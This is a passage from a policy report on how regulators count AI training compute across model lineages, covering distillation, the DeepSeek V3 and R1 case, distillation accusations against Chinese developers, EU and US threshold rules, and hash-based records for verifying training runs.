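### How firm the tenfold estimate is

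Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model reuse can save up to about ten times the training compute. By reuse they mean distillation and two related methods from RL. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new one, which may go on to surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. Their evidence is of several kinds:

| Example | What the developers reported |
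|---|---|
| MiniLLM (distilled language models) | Same performance with 60% less compute |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| DistilBERT | 40% smaller than its teacher |
| Orca | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT, one of its teachers |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute in distillation from a Llama 2 model |
| Kickstarted agents | Same performance in 9.58 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnated agents | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

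For language models, only the first row compares the compute needed to reach the same performance with and without a teacher, which is the relevant measure. A 60 per cent reduction is a factor of 2.5. The BERT rows compare model sizes, and the next two compare a student with a larger model that may still be better at many tasks. The last two rows make the comparison at equal performance, but for agents learning to play games or control simulated bodies.

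Pistillo and Villalobos arrive at a factor of ten by assuming that a distilled model can be ten times smaller than its teacher and that its compute falls in proportion. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation may not account for all of this 33-fold saving, because the last few per cent of performance usually take the most compute, and a model trained without a teacher could also have saved a great deal by giving them up.

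One can reasonably read 2.5 as a measured value for one set of small language models and ten as a plausible upper value. With a factor of 2.5, a student trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match an ordinary model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, while with a factor of ten the student would need only 10²⁵ FLOP.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

A teacher model may be descended from its student. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use DeepSeek-V3 to warn against narrow accounting. DeepSeek put V3's direct development costs at under $6 million, but that figure left out the training of R1, the stronger DeepSeek reasoning model that V3 had learned from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much greater.

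But R1 was built on V3. If a regulator defined each model's training-compute total by name, V3's total would include R1's and R1's would include V3's, so no finite totals would satisfy both rules.

The circle comes from using one name for several checkpoints. The order was probably as follows:

1. DeepSeek pre-trained a base model, V3-Base.
2. It had an early, internal R1 model, which had learned to reason through RL.
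3. It fine-tuned V3-Base, partly on answers from the early R1 model, and released the result as V3.
4. It went back to V3-Base and trained the R1 that it released in early 2025, using some data from V3.

Each checkpoint depends only on earlier ones, so each has a finite total. V3's total depends on which weights the early R1 model started from. If it started from V3-Base, the two models share their pre-training. Epoch AI's figure for the RL in R1-Zero is about a fifth of that pre-training. Using this figure as a stand-in for the early R1 model's RL, and counting the pre-training as 1, gives that model a total of about 1.2. V3's total is then also about 1.2, plus the small amounts for generating answers and fine-tuning, because each stage is counted once. Adding the early R1 model's total to V3's own pre-training would give 2.2 and count V3-Base twice. If the early R1 model instead started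 from an older DeepSeek model, that model's pre-training belongs in V3's lineage as well.

In the first case, the omission was smaller than Casper and colleagues suggest. RL uses chips about half as efficiently as pre-training (taking the middle of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges), so RL with a fifth as many operations as pre-training would need about 40 per cent as much chip time. If nearly all of the reported cost was for pre-training, adding the teacher's RL would bring it to about $8 million. A much higher figure would have to include the cost of an older base model or of experiments and abandoned runs, which Casper and colleagues also want to count.

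The US government objects to the same cost figure for a different reason. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. The advisory lists a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only to train later versions. The list may well be accurate for those versions, but it can't be used to work out the lineage of any particular checkpoint.

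### Teachers behind another company's interface

DeepSeek knew how much compute its own R1 had used, but a developer that sends questions to another company's model usually knows neither the model's size nor its training compute. The company that runs the model can see the questions and answers but not what the customer does with them, so neither party has all the numbers needed for the third count.

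Recent accusations against Chinese developers show how little can be calculated from outside. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of training their models on answers from its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the company wanted |
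|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scores for use in RL, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic did not report tokens or compute, but generous assumptions give a rough upper estimate. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens and Claude used 10¹² parameters for each token, the three companies' exchanges together would have taken about 16.5 million × 10,000 × 2 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of the European threshold.

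Training the student models on these exchanges takes even less compute. If Moonshot trained a model of Kimi K2.5's size on all 3.4 million exchanges, that would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of the model's estimated total. If the accusations are true, the first two counts would hardly change, but the third would rise by all of Claude's training compute, a figure only Anthropic has.

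Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute behind a closed model from context and from the market price of compute. This could work for the compute used to generate the model's answers, since a customer knows what it paid for them. But the customer can infer very little from that price about how much compute was used to train the model.

There is also disagreement about whether the distillation took place. Anthropic identified the companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model in question. Such evidence can show who asked the questions, but it is an inference that the answers were then used to train a particular model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

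Heavy traffic to a model can serve purposes other than distillation. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a later Anthropic report that Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its users' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes that Moonshot also trained on those answers, but reselling them alone would have produced the same traffic.

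According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek staff had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who objected that there was no evidence for this, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations.

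The September advisory from the three US agencies repeated the claim about Fable and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is from June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last weeks of K3's training. They might still have mattered a great deal, as the small amount of RL behind o1 did.

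*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory. China's foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. After the accusation about K3, China's commerce ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and added that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, titled *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

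The second part of that answer is true. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models. American companies have also trained on each other's outputs. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs.

The amount of such data may now be falling. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) puts the reduction at around 90 to 99 per cent, based on early evidence, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. A cut of that size would affect the student models' abilities but would not show up in their compute totals.

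### Objections to counting the teacher

Epoch AI argues that the teacher model's compute largely determines what a student model can learn, so a compute count that excludes it will underestimate the student's capabilities. The objections are about how to include the teacher's compute.

If each student's total includes all of its teacher's training, the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations can be counted thousands of times, because one teacher can have thousands of students. The repeated counting is not itself inconsistent, since models fine-tuned from the same parent share its compute in the same way. But those models start with all of the parent's weights, whereas a student may have learned very little from its teacher. Under this rule, a billion-parameter model trained as an exercise on a few thousand answers from the 405-billion-parameter teacher would be far above the European threshold.

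Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this but create a worse problem, because a developer could bring a model under the threshold by training another student, without changing the first model's weights. In the worked example, if students shared the teacher's compute equally, each student's total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵ with four students, above the threshold, and 8.8 × 10²⁴ with five, below it. Dividing the compute makes sense for a company deciding whether a teacher is worth training, but it doesn't measure what one student can do.

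A rule could instead count the teacher only if it supplied at least a certain number of tokens or a certain share of the student's training data. The accusations against Moonshot show why such a minimum is hard to set. A tenth of 1 per cent of a model's compute would fall below almost any minimum, yet the US agencies consider data on that scale central to the companies' progress. The minimum would miss the most valuable tokens if the agencies are right, though there is little reason to count those tokens otherwise.

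Public web text now includes a great deal of writing by chatbots. If 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set came from other models, that would be 150 billion tokens, about as many as in all the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, on the generous assumption used above. People who post this text rarely say which model wrote it, and the developer may not know that a model wrote it at all. A rule that counted the compute of every model whose outputs appear in the training data would add the compute of all the popular chatbots to almost every new model. A workable rule therefore has to depend on whether the developer deliberately generated, bought or collected a model's outputs for training, which the developer can record.

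## Rules for attributing compute to a model lineage

When a model's weights come from one developer and its training data from another, an attribution rule determines which of the developers' operations count towards the model's training-compute total. California's rule, which is one sentence long, and the EU's, which takes up most of an annex, can give very different totals for the same weights.

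### A lineage as a graph

The rules are easier to compare if one draws a model's ancestry as a graph. Each point in the graph is a checkpoint v with two numbers of its own: w(v), the operations in the training run that produced v, and g(v), the operations that went into generating data for that run. Arrows connect v to the earlier checkpoints it depends on, and there are two kinds:

- A weight link runs from u to v if v's training started from u's weights, or if someone made v by merging u with another model.
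- A data link runs from t to v if v learned from t's outputs.

Every arrow points from an earlier checkpoint to a later one, so the graph has no cycles. Let W(v) be the set containing v and every checkpoint reachable from v by following weight links backwards. Let A(v) be the set obtained in the same way by following both kinds of link.

A total should count each checkpoint in such a set once. The running total described earlier does this for a model with a single parent, but it fails for merged models. Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and developers mostly do it with models that descend from the same base. Adding the two models' totals then counts the base twice. If someone fine-tunes two copies of the merged model and merges those, the base counts four times, and after ten such rounds it counts 1,024 times. To avoid this, each developer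 has to pass on a list of the training runs behind its model, with an identifier for each run, because a single total doesn't show which runs two models share.

### The candidate rules

- *Last run only* counts w(v) and nothing else.
- *All runs by one developer* adds up w(u) for those checkpoints in W(v) that v's own developer trained.
- *All weight ancestors* adds up w(u) for every checkpoint in W(v), whoever trained it.
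- *Weight ancestors plus data generation* adds up w(u) + g(u) over the same set.
- *The same plus the teacher's training* also adds λ × (w + g) for each checkpoint that is in A(v) but not in W(v). With λ = 1 the rule counts all of the teacher's training, and with λ = 0.1 it counts a tenth.
- *A relative trigger* gives no total. It puts duties on a modifier if w(v) is more than a set fraction of the parent's total, such as a third.
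- *Whole project* counts everything that the developer spent on making the model, including abandoned branches, but nothing for open resources that it obtained for free. Casper and colleagues propose a rule of this kind.

### Five test cases

The cases below use the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. All the parent models have public weights.

- *Modified model.* One company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company adds 2.7 × 10²⁴.
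- *Chain.* A company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four unrelated modifiers then work on it in turn, and each adds 1.5 × 10²⁴.
- *Student.* A developer trains a model from random weights with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on text from another company's closed model. Generating the text took 10²⁴ FLOP and training the teacher took 4 × 10²⁵.
- *Merge.* Two developers each add 10²⁴ FLOP to the same base model, which took 7 × 10²⁴. A third developer averages the two results.
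- *Partner.* A company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it. Three months later its formal partner adds 2.5 × 10²⁴.

The totals are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so anything above 10 passes the threshold:

| Rule | Modified model | Chain | Student | Merge | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last run only | 2.7 | 1.5 | 6 | about 0 | 2.5 |
| All runs by one developer | 2.7 | 1.5 | 6 | about 0 | 2.5, or 10.5 if partners count as one |
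| All weight ancestors | 11.7 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Weight ancestors plus data generation | 11.7 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 10.5 |
| The same plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 11.7 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10.5 |
| The same plus all of the teacher's training | 11.7 | 12 | 47 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Relative trigger of one third | 30%, no duty | 14% at the last step, no duty | no parent | 0%, no duty | 31%, no duty |
| Whole project, open resources exempt | 2.7 | 1.5 | 7 | about 0 | 10.5 |

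(The whole-project figures would be higher if the developers had also run experiments or abandoned branches.)

The merged model's correct total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Someone who added the totals of the two models it was made from would count some of the compute twice, get 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and report the model by mistake.

The student model exceeds the threshold only if λ, the share of the teacher's training compute that the rule counts, is more than 7.5 per cent. No experiment supports one share over another. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's compute affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so no fixed share could be right for every teacher.

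The rules also need different information, and each has its own way of going wrong:

| Rule | What it misses | What it can count twice | What somebody must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last run only | All earlier training | Nothing | When the last run began |
| All runs by one developer | Other developers' training | Nothing | Which companies count as one developer |
| All weight ancestors | Generated data and teachers | The shared base of merged models | Every earlier run behind the weights |
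| Weight ancestors plus data generation | The teacher's training | Attempts in RL, if the figure for the training run already includes them | The size of the generating models, and how much output the developer discarded |
| The same plus the teacher's training | Little, but it greatly overstates a student that learned little | A base that teacher and student share | The training compute of closed models |
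| Relative trigger | Many small additions, and merges | A shared base in the parent's total | The parent's total |
| Whole project | Open parent models | Experiments that served several projects | Which work belonged to which project |

### What the EU guidelines count

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines comes closest to counting weight ancestors plus data generation. Providers should generally include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a model starts from existing weights or from merged models, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. The annex doesn't limit this to weights that the provider trained itself. The original and added compute therefore add up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the modified model in the test case.

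Compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, even if the developer discards some of the data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell from other public data. That justifies exempting chatbot text scattered over the web, but it is a weak reason to exempt a data set that the developer generated itself. In the earlier example of a student model with 70 billion parameters, the developer kept one generated token in twelve. The student's total was 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly all of it for generation. If the data had been public, the total would have been 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The exemption would be safer if it covered only data that other people had generated.

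The European Commission also exempts the compute used to train reward models and distillation teachers. (The annex calls a teacher a "parent model", although the student takes none of its weights.) The student's total in the test case is therefore 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This exemption seems to give companies a reason to use the unmarketed "incognito" teacher that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, but the law may apply to such a teacher directly. The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Using a teacher to train a student that is sold arguably fits that description, though it isn't among the Commission's examples.

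Under Section 2.2, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same model. Under a preliminary version of the guidelines, a provider's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, explains that in the final one a provider's later work never creates a new model. This is an improvement, because a provider can't argue that an update with a new name starts a new count.

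The broad definition causes a different problem when a provider makes several products from one base. Suppose it pre-trains the base with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then makes a coding model and a chat model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each product's weights took 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If both products count as one "model" because they share a lifecycle, that model's total could be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower figure seems right, since neither product benefits from the other's training, but the wording of section 2.2 also allows the higher one.

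### Who has duties for a modified model

The AI Act does not say when someone who modifies a model must comply as its provider, so the European Commission set a test in section 3.2 of its guidelines. The modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification, which according to the Commission's FAQ means documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model counts as one too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

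When a parent model is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, section 3.2 and the annex can together leave a modified model above the threshold with nobody required to notify the Commission. The modified model in the test case has a total of 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the annex. But the modifier added only 30 per cent of the parent's compute, so it is normally not a provider, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. A single modifier can cause this with any parent between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10²⁴ gives 10²⁵. With a chain of modifiers, the first model can be even smaller.

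The European Commission's reasoning for the one-third test helps to explain the gap. The Commission considers that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee, in its own risk assessment, the effects of a modification above one third. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Relying on the original provider's assessment is sensible when the parent model is above the threshold, but the provider of a parent below the threshold has no duty to assess systemic risks.

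The Commission has two ways to close the gap in a particular case. The one-third test is only indicative of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that a modification which takes a model past 10²⁵ FLOP makes such a change. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. In both cases it would first have to find out about the model.

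The outcome in the partner case depends on whom the partner was working for. If it trained the model on behalf of the first company, all 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP belong to one model and the first company has to notify the Commission. If it was working for itself, it added 31 per cent and neither has to notify the Commission. For models that a consortium develops, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider but decides case by case.

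If the estimates of the original and the added compute are each off by up to 30 per cent, the error the European Commission allows, an addition estimated at exactly one third of the original may really be anywhere from 18 to 62 per cent of it.

The definition of training compute also varies. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It uses the broader cumulative count for models with systemic risk and to decide whether a model has systemic risk. It remains unsettled whether generating attempts during RL contributes "directly" to the updates. Suppose a modifier spends 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on RL, starting from a parent model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it uses each generated token once, a quarter of the RL compute goes into generating attempts. The modifier has added 36 per cent of the parent's compute if generation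 counts and 27 per cent if it doesn't.

### When the parent's compute is unknown

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into its parent model, the European Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed amount. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a parent with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

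These fixed amounts are strict. If the first company in the modified-model case had published nothing, the modifier would become a provider after 3.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times less. As long as the parent exceeded the compute threshold for its class, the fixed amount can't be higher than a third of the parent's actual compute, so a modifier gains nothing by not knowing that figure. Oddly, a modifier that adds 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to this parent is a provider if it can't work out the parent's compute and normally isn't one if it can.

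The fixed amounts determine who is a provider, but there is no default figure for the parent's compute when calculating the total for the 10²⁵ threshold. If a modifier adds 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and knows only that the parent was below 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be anything from 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Someone usually knows a model's cumulative training compute. Providers must document their computational resources for the authorities, but the European Commission's FAQ does not list compute among the information they must give companies that build on their models. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both kinds of documentation. The figure is therefore hardest to get for open models below the threshold, where modifiers most need it. Lawmakers could require every open release to state its cumulative compute. Providers already have to report compute to two significant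 figures when they notify the Commission, and the same precision would be enough. Some providers would object that the number reveals something about their methods, but even a range would narrow the uncertainty a good deal.

### What the American statutes count

The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the compute used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's SB 53 uses the same wording.

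A developer that resumes training on its own model clearly has to add its runs together. The rule is less clear when the parent model belongs to someone else. "The original training run" could be anybody's, which would bring the rule close to counting all weight ancestors. But the rule counts later work only if "the developer", in the singular, did it. Suppose the chain from the test cases were ten times larger, to suit the American threshold. On a literal reading, the last modifier would add its own 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the original 6 × 10²⁵ and skip the three modifiers in between. It would report 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, although training the weights took 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total.

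A frontier model could also end up without a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of one. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a modifier adds 3 × 10²⁵. The result may well be a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the first company has not trained a frontier model, and the modifier has used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither may be a frontier developer on a literal reading. A court might instead include the inherited operations in what the modifier "used". Rulemaking under New York's act could also settle the question there.

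Deliberate splitting is easier to deal with. Under the New York act, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that planned to divide a training run between them could count as one developer.

New York's original act also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The rule gave the student model the teacher's legal status instead of adding the teacher's compute to the student's, so the student's developer needed to know only that the teacher was a frontier model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, so $5 million would buy about 5 × 10²⁴. The clause would therefore have applied to students trained with about a twentieth of the usual 10²⁶ threshold.

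The clause had its own weaknesses. According to Skadden, the definition of knowledge distillation required the student to be a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Someone would have had to test whether the capabilities matched, and avoiding such tests is one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. A developer could also have argued that a student as large as its teacher fell outside the definition.

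Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments removed the clause, along with a condition that the cost of a frontier model's compute exceed $100 million. The amended definitions no longer mention distillation, and a student model that starts from random weights is hardly a modification of its teacher.

Under both state laws, a developer has duties once it has trained a frontier model, even if it never releases it. The New York State Senate's text also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. When a company distils its own models, a large teacher is therefore already covered, even if the company keeps it to itself. A gap remains for students distilled from other companies' models.

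### Fixed limits on further training

Some texts avoid the lineage calculation by setting a separate limit for further training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵. A developer fine-tuning a model would have needed to know only whether the parent model was covered and how much compute the fine-tuning used. The fine-tuning limit equals 30 per cent of the parent's compute if the parent used 10²⁶ operations, and 3 per cent if it used 10²⁷. Casper and colleagues think such a two-part definition may appeal to regulators, because a modest amount of further work can substantially change a very capable model. The fine-tuning limit does not apply when the parent is just below the main threshold.

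The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has much lower limits, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. An inspector would have to establish whether a run started from an existing model, but would not need that model's full history. Unless someone adds up a model's post-training runs, a developer could do ten of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly as much as the treaty allows for training a model from scratch.

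The United States took a different approach to open models in its January 2025 export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It made an allowance for models derived from open-weight ones, presumably because export controls achieve little when anyone abroad can download the parent model. The government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

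### Counting the project instead of the model

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines for measuring training compute. Casper and colleagues knew of no other public guidelines when they wrote, and they object to most of the Forum's. The Forum would count only end-to-end training, leave out recomputation and discarded branches, and let the method of calculation depend on the context. Casper and colleagues argue that developers could then move much of their work into the categories that don't count.

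They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including what it uses to prepare the data, train a teacher model and evaluate the final model. If a developer trains several models and keeps the best, they would count all of them. For DeepSeek-V3, they would include the RL used to train its teacher, R1, which the European Commission's annex leaves out. On the rough figures given earlier, that would add about a fifth to V3's total.

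The whole-project count is hard to game, but it is a worse guide to what a model can do. A developer that does five training runs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps one does not get a model as capable as a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce. Epoch AI has found that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. If regulators switched to counting whole projects without changing the thresholds, many models with much smaller final runs would exceed them.

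Casper and colleagues exempt from the count activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show that these activities don't also make the model more capable. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging safety work. The Commission's annex counts such training because it updates the model's parameters. The amount of compute is probably small, and the developer's justification for an exemption would be hard to check.

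Their exemption for open resources has a much larger effect on lineages. They exempt these resources because the history of open models and data sets is often so badly documented that nobody can say how much compute went into them, and because anyone can already get an open model's abilities without effort by downloading it.

The argument about availability is reasonable if the threshold is meant to measure how much a developer adds to existing risks, but less convincing if it is a proxy for a model's capabilities. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 9 × 10²⁵ more, the resulting model has a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶, yet neither company has passed the American threshold on its own. The second model may be far more capable than the one anyone could download. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might treat further training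 separately when the open parent has already passed a threshold, but that would not cover this case, where the parent is below the threshold.

They anticipate that a developer might publish a half-finished model to exempt it. If the same developer released the resource within about six months before starting to develop the new model, regulators may want to count the compute used to make it. "Developer" includes companies in a formal partnership, so the partner in the test case would have to count all 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

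Six months is probably long enough to deter a company that would rather keep its weights secret. On Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, waiting six months to use a base model is equivalent to losing a factor of about 1.7 in compute. Publication also gives every competitor the same starting point. But companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights anyway, so the wait is the only deterrent for them.

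Cursor and Moonshot may count as one developer under the commercial arrangement behind Composer 2, depending on what the arrangement covers. Casper and colleagues' definition is meant for companies that formally collaborate to develop a model, and buying access to a finished model seems different.

Two of their other proposals would be useful under any rule. The first is a separate cost threshold, so that passing either threshold is enough. A developer that buys answers from a closed model often can't tell how much compute they took, but it has an invoice showing what they cost. The original New York act also combined cost and compute, but it required models trained directly to pass both thresholds, which makes a rule easier to avoid. The second proposal is an itemised report, in which the developer lists what it counted, what it left out and why. If the list also identified each run and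 each parent model, a regulator could calculate a model's total under several rules instead of relying on the developer's choice of rule.

### Separating the total from the duty

Training compute is an equally good guide to a model's abilities whoever did the training, so the total should include all weight ancestors, with each run counted once. It should also include the compute used to generate private data, because developers can otherwise move a growing part of their work out of the count. The case for adding the teacher's training compute is weaker, because nobody knows what share to add and the resulting figure would be a poor measure of what the student learned.

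But a rule that puts every duty on whoever pushes the total over the threshold would be unfair. Suppose an open model was trained with a total of 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A small firm that fine-tuned it with slightly more than 5 × 10²² FLOP, worth about $50,000 at the price used above, would have the same duties as the largest AI companies. The one-third test protects such firms, but it leaves some models above the threshold with no responsible provider.

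Regulators could keep most of the protection by attaching different duties to the two tests. A modifier whose work takes the total past the threshold would send a short notice naming the parent model and the amount of compute added. The full duties would apply only if the modifier's own addition was large, or if the regulator decided after reading the notice that they were warranted. Firms that add very little could be exempt from the notice too, as long as the next modifier had to include their compute in its total. This system depends on modifiers naming their parent models, which Cursor did not do when it announced Composer 2.

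## Checking which weights a training run started from

A regulator can count a model's weight ancestors only if it can tell which training runs are connected. Chip records don't show this, so the regulator needs other evidence linking the weights at the start of one run to those at the end of an earlier one.

### A record that links runs

Developers could provide this evidence by filing a short record for each run. It would have four entries: a hash (a short fingerprint) of the starting weights, a hash of the final weights, the number of operations, and the identity of the chips. A chain of three runs might look like this, with invented hashes:

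| Run | Starting weights | Final weights | Operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fresh, from a random seed | 9c1e | 5 × 10²⁵ | Company A |
| 2 | 9c1e | 52b7 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Company A |
| 3 | 52b7 | e08d | 3 × 10²⁵ | Company B |

The regulator looks up which run produced the starting weights, and repeats this for each earlier run until it reaches one that started from scratch. It then adds up the operations along the chain. The running total is 5 × 10²⁵ after the first run, 9 × 10²⁵ after the second and 1.2 × 10²⁶ after the third, which is above the American threshold.

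The weak point is the first entry. Here is what happens to the final total if only the record of run 3's starting weights changes, or if run 2's record goes missing:

| What the records contain | Total for the final model |
|---|---|
| Run 3 started from 52b7 (the truth) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Run 3 started from 9c1e, skipping a generation | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Run 3 started from fresh weights | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Run 3 started from 52b7, but nobody has a record of run 2 | 3 × 10²⁵ plus an unknown amount |

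The operations reported for run 3 are correct in every row and match the chips' logs. The regulator should treat the total in the last row as unknown until somebody supplies the missing record. If its database filled the gap with a zero, losing a record would be the easiest way to lower a total.

Changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so converting a model to another number format breaks the chain even if no training has taken place. Developers would have to record conversions as runs with no training operations. For merged models, the record needs several starting hashes.

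Matching hashes prove that two records refer to the same weights. The regulator also has to check whether run 3 loaded those weights, because a developer can write any hash in the first column.

### Fresh starts and named parents

A developer could report one long training run as several short ones. Shavit's remedy is to have developers prove that every run started from fresh weights. For this to work, they would have to generate the starting weights with a publicly known random-number generator and a short seed. The verifier can then run the generator with the same seed and compare the result with the declared starting weights.

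The seed has to be short, because if it could be as long as the weights, a developer might be able to disguise a trained model as a random one. A 64-bit seed allows only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ starting points, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. There is therefore practically no chance that any 64-bit seed will reproduce already-trained weights.

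The rule would also have to specify the random-number generator exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that a standard random-number function in the PyTorch software could give different numbers for long inputs even with the same seed, so they had to write their own replacement for one part of their training code.

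Shavit's rule covers every run, so taken literally it would prohibit fine-tuning existing models. To work for lineages, it needs a second option that lets a run start from a parent model instead of a seed, provided the run names the parent and the parent has its own record. Open models released before the rule would need a one-off entry with an estimated total for training compute, which would be rough for models whose developers published nothing.

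A developer could still declare a genuine seed and then start training from different weights. To rule this out, the verifier must check that training from the declared start produces the declared result.

### Re-running parts of a run

The developer's evidence of which weights a run started from is the training transcript, which includes the data order, settings and checkpoints. The checkpoints should include the optimiser's state, because nobody can resume training accurately without it.

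Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier re-runs only some segments, each from one checkpoint to the next.

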